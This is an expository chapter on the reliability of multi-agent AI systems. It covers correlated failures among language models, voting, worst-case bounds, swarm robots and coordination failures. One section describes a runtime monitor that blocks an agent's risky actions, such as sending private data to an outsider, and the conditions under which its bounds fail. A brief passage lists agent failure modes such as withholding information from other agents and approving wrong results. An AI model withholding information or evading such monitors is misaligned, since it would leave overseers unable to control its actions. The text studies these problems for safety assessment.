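Estimating the difficulty of every kind of demand takes a lot of data. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s settled on a cruder measure, a single number β that Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. β is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable all the redundant components at once.

Take three voting agents that each fail 10% of the time, and set β at one half. A shared cause then strikes on 5% of demands, and all three agents fail. On the other 95% of demands each agent fails independently with probability 5.26%, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%, and at least two of the three fail 0.80% of the time. The system's failure probability is

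0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080 = 5.8%,

compared with 2.8% if all the failures were independent. A larger vote could never get below 5%.

Shared failures matter more when the agents are more reliable. If each agent fails only 1% of the time and β is still one half, the vote's failure probability is 0.51%, 17 times the 0.03% it would be if the agents failed independently. Even a β of 10%, near the top of the range engineers usually assume for hardware, would raise it to 0.12%.

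The beta factor leaves out causes that affect only some agents, such as a fault shared by just Gemini and Qwen in the chemical-hazard vote. More elaborate versions give pairs and larger groups their own probabilities, but this means estimating more numbers. Plant engineers can estimate them from decades of maintenance records, whereas evidence about language models is recent and limited.

### Shared errors among language models

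Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, compared the answers of 37 language models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict, and this was true of every pair. All 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and on seven of these at least 36 models picked the same wrong option. In six of the seven, though, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct, so some apparent model errors were errors in the test.

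*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection.

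These percentages cover only cases where two models have both failed, so they don't measure how often models fail together. They matter for a vote among three agents because two wrong answers win only if they match.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even after allowing for company and, where known, architecture and size. By their regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong. The researchers suggest that newer models are converging. Part of the effect may instead come from faulty questions, which make up a larger share of a strong model's "errors". Whatever the cause, it makes choosing agents for a vote harder, because weak agents lower the vote's accuracy and the strongest agents are the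 most likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

Shared errors also affect measurement, because a model grading another marks the wrong answers they share as correct. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company. An assessor who uses such a judge to count failures will tend to underestimate how often a weaker agent fails.

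### An experiment on pairs of agents

Measuring how often agents fail together requires running them on the same tasks and counting the joint failures. In the August 2026 preprint *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj did this with 18,000 retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. In each mission, one agent passed its work to a second, and ordinary program code checked whether each had met its requirements. The first agent was always Mistral Small 24B. The second was another instance of the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B), or a model from Google (Gemma 3 12B). Each pairing ran 6,000 missions.

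| Second agent | It fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, observed | Share of missions with any failure on which both fail | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model, different vendor | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 79.5% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the agents failed independently. Using a different model lowered the ratio significantly, though it stayed above 100.

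Switching to a different vendor did not significantly lower the odds ratio any further. The share of failures in common rose from 73.6% to 79.5%, but this is because Ministral, a weak model, failed alone on 757 missions. Each of those counts as a failure not in common, which lowered the earlier figure. The authors had registered the hypothesis that dependence would fall at both steps, and they report that it failed at the vendor step. Changing the vendor did lower the odds ratio significantly in a smaller experiment with two agents working in parallel, but not in another with three voting agents. With only one substitute model from each vendor, the results are weak evidence about vendors in general.

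When agents tend to fail on the same missions, multiplying their individual rates gives the wrong reliability for the system. Two instances of Mistral Small both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates gives 38.1%. A pipeline of the two is therefore more reliable than the series formula predicts, but they are much less reliable than predicted as each other's backup.

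The 90% figure overstates what two copies of a model share, because the second agent also worked from the first one's output. When the researchers used xAI's Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Mistral Small's failure rate as the second agent fell from 37.2% to 5.9%, so the quality of the first agent's output clearly mattered. The voting experiment gives a cleaner comparison, because its agents never saw each other's work. In that experiment, two copies of Mistral Small both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed. A beta-factor model would need a β of about 90% to reproduce that overlap.

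Some of the remaining dependence may come from the experiment itself. The missions came from six generators, and if every small model struggles with one kind of mission, the models would tend to fail together, which is the effect Eckhardt and Lee's variance term describes. A different mix of missions would then give a different figure. All the agents were also limited to 160 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and under those settings Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 returned nothing on 1,352 of 2,000 missions. The limit is another shared cause, and it may have affected the other models.

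The three models in the main experiment are small, and each failed on more than a third of its missions. Grok 4.5 failed on only 1.7%, but Bhardwaj and colleagues paired it with Mistral Small, not with a second copy of Grok. It is still unknown how often two copies of a leading model fail together. The authors also wrote both the agents' requirements and the code that judged them. This could distort the absolute failure rates, but it is less likely to explain the gap between pairings, since the requirements and code were the same for all of them.

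### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

Some published reliability figures depend almost entirely on the assumption that models err independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Lyzr that breaks a job into small steps, gives each step to several cheap language models and accepts the most common answer. The paper reports that when up to 13 models with a 5% error rate vote, the system makes 3.4 errors per million steps, which is the manufacturing quality target known as Six Sigma.

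The paper lists independence as its first assumption, and an appendix states that the error rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula". The paper does not report how many steps were tested. Demonstrating a rate of 3.4 errors per million with 95% confidence would take about 880,000 error-free steps.

The published figure of 3.4 failures per million steps does not match the formula either. With 13 independent agents that each fail 5% of the time, a majority fails about once per million steps. The system also starts with five agents, not 13, and adds more only when they disagree too much. At least four of the first five will be wrong on about 30 steps per million, and if those four give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without asking for more votes.

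Correlation reduces reliability far more. Patel and colleagues measured an error correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and their formula treats this correlation like a beta factor. With probability 0.08 all the agents share one outcome, which is wrong 5% of the time, and otherwise they are independent. This gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. Patel and colleagues say the target can still be met with a correlation of up to 0.99, but solving their formula for 13 agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

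The actual vote failure rate can exceed the one this formula gives, although the paper presents the formula as an upper bound. In the example above with easy and hard demands, the programs' failures have a correlation of 0.30. For three such programs, the formula gives a vote failure rate of 2.0%, but the actual rate is 3.7%.

Voting may still be worth the cost here. If 4,000 errors per million is about right, the vote makes one error for every twelve that a single cheap model makes. But the evidence does not support a rate anywhere near 3.4 errors per million, and the authors also acknowledge that voting cannot correct a mistake that all the models share.

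### Assuming nothing about dependence

An assessor who doesn't trust independence can instead work out the worst result that the individual failure rates allow. If m agents succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, then whatever the dependence between them,

P(all succeed) ≥ max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, from the middle of the twentieth century. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the sum is 3 and the guaranteed floor for all four succeeding is 3 − 3 = 0, because each agent might fail on a different quarter of the demands. Independence would give 32%. The gap is much smaller when the agents are good. Four agents at 99% have a floor of 96%, practically the same as under independence.

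A majority vote among three agents can fail more often than a single agent. If each agent fails on 5% of demands, there are 0.15 failures per demand on average. The vote fails when at least two agents fail, so if failures always came in pairs, it would fail on 7.5% of demands. Without evidence about how the agents' failures are related, an assessor can't assume the vote is more reliable than one agent.

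*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies the same worst-case reasoning while an agent is running. A monitor allows or blocks the agent's next action, such as sending a file to an outsider. In the paper's example, an agent uses a tool to remove private data from file A, merges the result with file B and tries to send it. File A has a 90% chance of containing private data, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool fails 10% of the time.

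If these events are independent, the outgoing file contains private data with probability 27.2%. In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A contains private data and file B does not, which raises the probability to 10% + 20% = 30%. A monitor that blocks files at 30% or above would stop this file if it used the worst case, but send it if it assumed independence.

The exact calculation must cover every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each new event. The researchers so developed an approximation that tracks only pairs of events and never understates the risk. On 197 sequences of computer commands, with a risk limit of 50%, it flagged every action that the exact worst case would block. A simulation that assumed independence flagged 83%. The correct answers in this test were worst-case calculations, and the researchers had generated the input probabilities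 at random, so the results don't measure how often agents leak data.

Assuming independence can also overstate risk. When the researchers specified that the input files tended to be sensitive together, 39% of the actions that the independent simulation blocked at a 20% limit were within the limit. An assessor therefore can't assume that correcting for dependence will always move the risk estimate in the same direction.

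The method covers one agent's sequence of tool calls, not a team of agents. On long sequences that combine many files, its bound can reach 100% even when each risk is small, and a monitor using that bound would then block everything.

### Measuring joint outcomes

Assessors can tighten worst-case bounds by adding information about dependence between agents. They usually fit a statistical model to data on how often pairs of agents succeed together. In one common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, each agent has a hidden score that is partly its own and partly shared by all agents, and it fails when that score falls below a threshold. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how such a model can go wrong without any warning sign.

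In one example, three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and every pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Under the Gaussian model, all three succeed on 39.2% of missions. But another joint distribution with the same individual and pair rates has a three-way success rate of only 33.0%. Data on individual agents and pairs can't distinguish the two distributions.

The authors drew samples from this second distribution, fitted the Gaussian model and calculated a 95% lower confidence bound each time. The bound was at or below the true value in 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% with 2,000. More data made the certificate worse because the confidence interval shrank around 39.2%, while the wider interval from a small sample sometimes included the true value. When the Gaussian model was correct, the bound was at or below the true value in 94% to 96% of trials at every sample size. The authors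 chose the second distribution to expose the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how far off a Gaussian model would be for real agents.

Their own certificate uses measured joint outcomes without choosing a model. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations, each with an unknown probability. Each measured rate, such as how often agents 1 and 3 both succeed, limits the sum of some of those probabilities. A linear program, a standard method for optimising a quantity under such limits, finds the lowest probability of all four succeeding that fits the measurements. To allow for sampling error, they replace each measured rate with an interval wide enough that all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence.

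In a test on 717 missions with four copies of the same model, the program certified a floor of 0.2455 from the success rates of individual agents and pairs. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the floor to 0.4116. Both values are far above the floor of zero that the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds give for four agents that each succeed 75% of the time.

The same optimisation can handle a vote if it maximises the probability that a majority fails. In the example with easy and hard demands, each of the three programs fails 5% of the time and each pair fails together 1.69% of the time. If an assessor knew those rates exactly, the vote's failure probability would be between 1.7% and 5.1%. The upper bound is lower than the 7.5% obtained from individual rates alone, but no better than the failure rate of a single program. To get the exact figure of 3.7%, the assessor would also need to know how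 often all three programs fail together.

When a team has run all its agents on the same missions, it is simpler to count how often they all succeed. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the 717 missions, which gives an ordinary 95% lower bound of about 50%, well above the 41.16% from the linear program. The linear program is for cases where nobody has run the whole system, for instance where logs cover every group of three agents but never all four. It grows quickly with the number of agents, and 50 agents would have about 10^15 combinations of success and failure.

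Teams that test the whole system often watch the results and stop once the numbers look good, which invalidates an ordinary confidence bound. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest a test that works like a series of bets. The team starts with one unit of money and bets part of it on the success of each mission, at odds that would be fair if the system's reliability were exactly the level it must exceed. If the money ever grows twentyfold, the team certifies the system. A system whose chance of success never exceeds that level, whatever has happened on earlier missions, has at most a 5% chance of being certified, no matter when the team stops. Dependence between the agents does not affect this guarantee, because the test uses only the outcome of the whole system.

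Like certificates for a single agent, these cover only the demands and model versions tested. They also depend on how the agents were arranged. If a vendor updates a model that several agents use, those agents all change at once, and the team has to measure their joint failures again.

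## Failures that arise from interaction

The calculations so far start from agents that fail, independently or together, but a group can also fail while every agent in it meets its own specification. Suppose two delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, each programmed to let the other go first. Both wait, so neither parcel arrives. A fault tree built from component failures omits this case because no component has failed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that interactions between controllers can cause accidents even if each one works as designed, so checking every component can't replace checking the system.

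A fault in one agent can also disable healthy ones. The structure functions in the earlier sections treat each agent as either working or failed, and the drone example assumes that a failed drone drops out. An agent with a partial failure no longer does its job but still influences the others, so it can do more damage than an agent that has stopped altogether.

### A swarm held back by one robot

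Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied ten small wheeled robots that travel as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot's beacon sensor detects whether the beacon's light reaches it, but not the light's direction. The robots stay together because each one turns towards the centre of the group if it hasn't had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds. Robots with a clear line to the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, and this difference moves the group towards the beacon. A single robot can't find the beacon, and in the researchers' trials the behaviour needed at least five robots.

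The researchers wrote these rules by hand, and the robots learned nothing. The experiment is still relevant to learned agents because the failures depend on how the robots affect each other, not on whether their rules were learned. It does not show how often learned policies would fail this way.

If a robot in the swarm loses power, it becomes an obstacle and the others go round it. If only its motors fail, its infrared emitters keep flashing, so the others still count it as part of the group. They keep turning back towards it, and it acts as an anchor. Winfield and Nembrini (2005) had predicted this in *Safety in Numbers* for an earlier swarm whose robots stayed together by radio. They listed the faults one robot could have and worked out how each would affect the group. A robot with a broken radio would wander off harmlessly, and a broken beacon sensor would make almost no difference, but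 they judged motor failure potentially serious.

Bjerknes and Winfield ran each case ten times and measured how long the group took to get clear of the failed robots. The baseline is the time the group would take to leave a failed robot behind if that robot did not slow the group down.

| Failed robots | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no slowing | 328 s | 174 s |
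| One, completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two, completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One, motors dead but signals live | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two, motors dead but signals live | 1,279 s | – |

One dead robot added 59 seconds, but this is less than the standard error of the difference (about 69 seconds), so the delay may be due to chance. One robot whose motors had failed but which was still signaling added 551 seconds, nearly four standard errors. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs, and even in some of those, healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

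On these figures, a robot that detected its own motor failure and switched off its emitters would delay the group much less. Bjerknes and Winfield suggest giving the other robots this job, and compare it to an immune system. They cite an earlier algorithm in which working robots detect failed ones and physically remove them, but warn that a partial failure may be hard for other robots to detect.

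### From ten robots to forty

In Bjerknes and Winfield's model, which allows for the anchoring effect, a swarm survives if enough robots keep working for as long as it takes to get clear of a failed one. This model replaced the k-out-of-n formula they started with, which seems to imply that a larger swarm is safer, because a swarm of forty that needs only five working robots can lose 35.

A swarm of ten robots never stopped when one robot anchored it but often did when there were two, so the researchers require at least 90% of the robots to be working. They then estimate how recovery time depends on the number of robots, N. The swarm's diameter is proportional to √N and its speed to 1/√N. A robot can fail anywhere in the group, so on average the swarm has to move half its diameter to leave it behind. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a time proportional to N. Since ten robots took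 879 seconds to recover, the researchers estimate the recovery time as 87.9 × N seconds.

The last ingredient is a mean time to failure of eight hours, or 28,800 seconds, for each robot. The chance that a robot keeps working throughout one recovery is then

p = e^(−87.9N / 28,800),

and the reliability of the swarm is the probability that at least 0.9N of the N robots do so.

For ten robots, p is 0.970. The probability that none of them fails is 0.737 and the probability that exactly one fails is 0.228, so the reliability is 0.965. Under the revised model, then, the chance of losing the swarm in those 879 seconds is about 1 in 29. It would be about 1 in 7 million if five working robots were enough and failed robots did not hinder the others.

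For forty robots, recovery takes 3,516 seconds, almost an hour, and p falls to 0.885. The swarm can tolerate four failures, but the expected number is 4.6, and the reliability is only 0.507. Extra robots don't help because the swarm always tolerates the same share of failures, 10%, while the share that fails during a recovery grows with the size of the swarm and passes 10% at about 35 robots. If the robots were more reliable, with a mean time to failure of 24 hours, the swarm could grow from about 20 robots to about 70 and still have a reliability of roughly 0.9.

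These figures are for one recovery period, not a whole mission, and the period is four times as long for forty robots as for ten. Over the same length of time, ten robots would have to get through four recovery periods in a row. If the swarm started each one at full strength, the probability of this would be 0.87, so most of the gap remains.

The hardware trials used at most ten robots, and the figure for forty depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. The following results come from changing one assumption at a time.

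| Assumption | Reliability of forty robots |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.51 |
| 80% of the robots are enough | 0.97 |
| Recovery takes 879 s at any size | 0.99 |
| Half of all failures are clean and harmless | 0.91 |
| Recovery time is two standard errors shorter | 0.77 |
| Recovery time is two standard errors longer | 0.28 |

The researchers acknowledge that the 90% threshold is the weakest of these assumptions. Eight anchoring robots scattered through a group of forty pose a different problem from two in a group of ten, and results from the smaller group don't show which is worse. The threshold is also only approximate for ten robots. In the model, two failures are always fatal, although the swarm survived them in 6 of 10 runs, and one failure is never fatal, although ten successful runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. The eight-hour figure comes from a study of 13 other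 robots from three manufacturers.

The general conclusion depends less on these numbers. If the swarm needs any fixed share of its robots and recovery time keeps growing with size, reliability must eventually fall as the swarm grows. With a 90% threshold, expected failures exceed the limit at about 35 robots, and lowering the threshold to 80% only raises that number to about 73. A swarm that recovers in the same time at any size could avoid this problem, but its team would have to test larger groups to show that recovery time stays constant.

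### When learned policies don't fit together

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train for a shared reward, and they can learn choices that work well only in combination. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices, even though each agent picks the action that its own estimates rate highest. Suppose two agents have to cover two landmarks and both head for the same one. Either choice would have been fine if the other agent had gone elsewhere. (Agents that meet unfamiliar partners have a related problem, which the next section covers.)

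Testing for such failures takes a lot of computation because the number of joint situations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Gross and colleagues therefore try to predict which starting positions are worth running. Each agent's network estimates the total future reward, or Q-value, of every action the agent could take. Since the agents share a reward, their highest Q-values should be about equal. If one agent's highest estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one is probably wrong.

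Their method, DisQ, adds up these differences over all pairs of agents and runs a test only if the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold from 25 trial episodes so that about 10% of starting positions qualify. Calculating the total takes one pass through each network and no simulation.

The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments, with up to 1,000 tests per experiment and 25 repetitions. They counted a run as a failure if its reward fell in roughly the lowest 5% of those the same agents earned under random testing. In one environment, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener which landmark to go to. With separately trained agents, random testing found 1,250 failures in 25,000 runs, the 5% that the definition guarantees. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new starting positions from the worst ones found so far, raised the failure rate to 10.8%.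 With DisQ added as a filter, the algorithm ran only 4,444 tests, and 22.7% of them failed. The unfiltered algorithm found more failures in total (2,691 against 1,008), so the filter is useful mainly when each run takes a lot of time or computation.

DisQ did worse than random testing when three agents with a shared network had to spread out over three landmarks. Only 3.4% of the tests it selected at random failed. DisQ made no useful difference in a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies. In 63% to 85% of the failures in that game, the agents' estimates never diverged beyond the threshold, so agreement between agents is poor evidence that they will succeed. With two separately trained agents in the landmark task, the estimates diverged in 82% of failures, but they had diverged at the start, the only moment DisQ checks, in only 22%.

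A low reward can also result from one agent acting badly rather than from a failure of coordination. Gross and colleagues checked their labels against events they could observe directly. In the landmark task with two separately trained agents, collisions occurred in 47.6% of the failures and 21.7% of the other runs. The listener ended up nearest the wrong landmark in about 99% of the failures, but also in about 64% of the other runs. A threshold set relative to the agents' usual performance can therefore pass runs that a user would reject.

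The tests give developers concrete failures to examine, but none of these percentages is a probability of failure on demand. The definition fixes the rate for random testing in advance, and the search selects for difficult starting positions instead of drawing them from the operational profile.

### Finding the agent that failed first

When the listener goes to the wrong landmark, the speaker may have sent the wrong message, or the listener may have responded wrongly to the right one. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find the agent that started a failure. The method first monitors each agent by changing its observations slightly and measuring how far the effect on its preferred action departs from a linear prediction. It raises an alarm when the departure is well outside the range seen in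 fault-free runs, because small changes in what the agent observes could then cause large changes in what it does.

The first agent to trigger an alarm may not be the source of the failure, because a small deviation by one agent may have a large effect on a sensitive teammate. In one run with five agents, researchers interfered with agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 triggered the first alarm at step 7, while agent 3's signal stayed fairly low.

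A second stage works backwards from the alarm to correct such errors. It uses a critic, a network that estimates the value of all the agents' combined actions. The critic's first derivatives measure how strongly each teammate's action affects the flagged agent, and its second derivatives indicate whether a small deviation will grow or shrink. The method traces the strongest influence that amplifies deviations to the teammate responsible, then repeats the search from that teammate until it finds no earlier source.

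The researchers tested this on the landmark task and on a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, using two training algorithms. The first alarm alone identified the right agent in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, and the full method did so in 88.2% to 99.4%.

They also tested the measure of influence directly, by forcing the same bad action once at a moment rated critical and once at a moment rated robust. If the measure works, the action should cause longer instability at the critical moment. It did in 71% to 82% of the comparisons on the landmark task, but in 55% to 60% of those in the StarCraft battle, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

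These accuracy figures come from failures that the researchers caused by forcing a single agent to take its worst action, and the method assumes that every failure has a single source. When the two robots in the corridor keep yielding to each other, neither one is the sole source of the failure. Using the method in that case may lead engineers to retrain one robot when they should change the rule for who goes first.

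### Failures in teams of language models

Language-model agents usually coordinate in ordinary language, and people can read the record, or trace, of what they wrote and did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed a failure taxonomy called MAST from 150 such traces. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks for building agent teams.

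MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group, system design problems, includes agents ignoring the constraints of the task or repeating steps. For the second, inter-agent misalignment, *LumiMAS* (2025) lists modes such as withholding information that another agent needs, ignoring other agents' input, and restarting a conversation so that the context is lost. The third, task verification, includes stopping too early and approving a wrong result.

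The blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations* reports 94% agreement between the automated labeller and human labels, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and these two numbers imply that chance alone would give about 74% agreement. The labels are therefore good enough to show broad patterns, but perhaps not small differences between systems.

A failure mode that appears in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to a different set of agents and found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 59% of failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. To identify a harmful pattern, an assessor has to compare failed runs with successful ones, which a taxonomy built only from failures doesn't allow. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent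 LLM Systems* (2026) has this limitation because it covers only incorrect runs. Its taxonomy does allow several labels per run, because one failure can have several interacting causes.

Some failures come from the procedure the agents follow. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's estimates and the group abandoned a correct minority view. An agent that revises its answer after criticism may be doing what its instructions require. Discussion before a vote can also remove the independence that makes voting useful. In another case from the paper, a pipeline produced a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

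Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone will not prevent all of these failures, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail (quoted by Patel and colleagues). The traces Cemri and colleagues studied came from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generation, so the frequency of each failure mode has probably changed.

Sometimes a better model is enough to make a team of agents reliable. In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) tested three agents that processed invoices. One read the documents, another handled the database, and a third coordinated the work and made the final decision. On 1,980 test cases, the team succeeded 13.9% of the time with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 100% of the time with the 32-billion-parameter version, but only 95.1% of the time with the 72-billion-parameter version. Most of the smaller models'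 failures happened because an agent called a tool incorrectly or didn't call it at all. However, all 12 categories in the paper's taxonomy of failures concern tool calls, so the study could not have identified a misunderstanding between agents as the cause of a failure.

### Silent failures and disagreeing judges

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 agent systems at least 20 times each and classified failures by the output. Of the failures, 47.6% were missing details or incomplete answers, 27.7% were wrong facts, 16.0% were empty answers, 6.4% were software exceptions, 1.9% were timeouts and 0.5% were other failures. About three-quarters were therefore plausible-looking answers with no error signal. An operator who counted only exceptions and timeouts would have found about one failure in twelve.

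This breakdown doesn't show how many of the failures came from interaction, because a wrong fact may come from one agent's mistake or from a misunderstanding between two. In one recurring pattern, an agent found the correct answer and passed it to a second agent, whose job was to revise the plan. The second agent kept rejecting the answer until time ran out, and the breakdown records such a run as a timeout.

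The arrangement of the agents also affected how much a better component helped. Ma and colleagues gave the same tasks to several designs, including a specialised one for looking up information and a general one that makes a plan and then carries it out. The specialised design averaged 70.6% accuracy, and the general one 48.3%. Adding web search improved accuracy in 83% of the runs with the specialised design, but in a third of the runs with the general one, where median accuracy fell slightly. The series formula cannot account for this fall, because in that formula a more reliable component cannot make the system less reliable. The tasks were question answering, which favours the specialised design, so the ranking might be different for other work.

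How a failure is classified depends on the judge. Ma and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify failures with access to runtime signals, then asked three other models to classify them from the answers alone. When the agents in one run apologised and said their tools could not find the information, one judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. Judges without the runtime signals also had trouble recognising timeouts, and could count a run as a success because the right answer appeared somewhere in its history.

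The judges often agreed on whether an answer was broadly right, even when they disagreed about what had gone wrong. An estimate of how often the system fails may therefore be more reliable than a breakdown of the causes, if the judges also know whether the run finished.

Identifying the responsible agent is harder still. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 language-model systems, with annotations marking the agent and step responsible. The best of three automated methods found the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Those results are from early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was a leading reasoning model. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists later approaches, including AgenTracer, a model trained on runs that its developers had replayed with changes or injected with faults. Replaying a run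 with one step changed gives better evidence of a cause than reading the log, but it may not identify a single responsible agent if the failure depended on the behavior of two.

An assessor who tests the whole system can count failures without knowing their causes. The causes matter when developers replace an agent and want to reuse the old test results, because they must then argue that the new agent won't affect the others differently. That argument requires a complete account of how the agents influence one another, but most of the methods in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* work from execution traces without explicitly using the pattern of communication between agents. Even a map of the intended connections may omit a real channel, such as a file that two supposedly isolated agents can both read and change.

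## Other agents as part of the operating conditions

An agent can pass every test alongside one set of agents and fail alongside another. A driverless car that merges safely among patient drivers may crash among drivers who close the gap. The car also affects how those drivers behave, since an abrupt merge makes the driver behind brake. If an assessor tests a new version of the car on demands recorded with the old version, those demands may differ from the ones the new version would face on the road.

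### Failure probability and the joint policy

For a single agent with policy π, the probability of failure on demand is

p(π) = Σ D(x) × f(x; π),

where x runs over the kinds of demand, D is the operational profile and f is the chance that the agent fails on a demand of that kind. Replacing the agent changes only f. When n agents act together, their joint policy affects the profile too:

p(π₁, …, πₙ) = Σ D(x; π₁, …, πₙ) × f(x; π₁, …, πₙ).

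Suppose the driver behind brakes hard in 1% of a car's merges. The car's planner, the software that chooses its path, crashes in 1% of those merges and in 0.001% of the others, or about 1.1 times per 10,000 merges overall. A new planner halves both crash rates, but it merges so abruptly that drivers brake hard 3% of the time. A test that assumed the old 1% braking rate would estimate 0.55 crashes per 10,000 merges, but the actual rate on the road is 1.55. The new planner therefore crashes more often overall than the old one, even though it is safer both when the driver behind brakes hard and when they don't.

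The same dependence exists during training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that agents that train together adapt to each other and so determine which situations they encounter. A new partner changes those situations.

Driving simulators show the effect because developers can change the traffic while keeping the same planner. The nuPlan simulator recreates scenes from recorded human driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes one mode in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, and another in which they react to the car ahead by a simple rule. The developers did not make pedestrians and cyclists reactive because their behaviour is hard to model. According to *CaRL* (2025), planners trained to imitate human drivers scored 85 to 90 in replayed traffic but struggled to adapt to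 cars that reacted.

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced the simple rule with a neural network trained on driving data, whose cars yield, change lanes and cut in. They then ran the same planners in both kinds of traffic. These results come from the harder of their two sets of scenes, and the score combines safety, comfort and progress.

| Planner | Score, rule-based traffic | Score, learned traffic | Scenes without a major failure, learned traffic |
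|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 | 80.88% |
| PlanTF (neural network) | 60.34 | 73.41 | 79.41% |
| Replay of the human driver's route | 68.80 | 85.85 | 91.54% |

PlanTF went from 15 points behind PDM-Closed to 6 points ahead, although neither planner had changed. Even the human driver's route scored only 68.80 among rule-based cars, presumably because those cars behaved differently from the ones the driver had met. The learned traffic was closer to the recordings on the researchers' measures of realism, but it may also favour learned planners, which imitate the same sort of driving. The last column is the closest to a measure of reliability, and PDM-Closed stayed slightly ahead there.

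### The argument against validation by mileage

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, used this dependence to argue that developers can't establish a planner's safety by collecting miles of driving data. They aimed for one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate.

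Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors' main objection to demonstrating safety through miles driven is that any change to the planning software, even a single line, calls for a new data collection on the same scale as the first. A planner's choices affect what other road users do, so a recording made with one planner doesn't show how they would have responded to another. Developers can still test perception on recordings, because recognising a pedestrian in a recorded image doesn't change what the pedestrian did.

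Testing a planner in a simulator requires someone to validate the simulated drivers. Suppose that a simulator predicts the accident rate of planner π to within one in a billion. The developer then switches to planner π′, which once in 100 million times does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that reaction, since π never provoked it. Its accuracy for π therefore does not guarantee its accuracy for π′, and the authors consider validating a simulator to be at least as hard as validating the planner.

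The argument is sound as a point about guarantees, but it goes too far if it means that old data are worthless. Suppose a developer adds a rule that changes the planner's actions on a share δ of trips. On all the other trips the two planners act identically, so nearby drivers have nothing new to react to, and the failure probability can change by at most δ. The developer can even estimate δ from recordings, because a recorded trip remains valid up to the first moment when the new planner would have acted differently. (This assumes that other drivers don't change their habits after meeting the new planner on earlier trips.)

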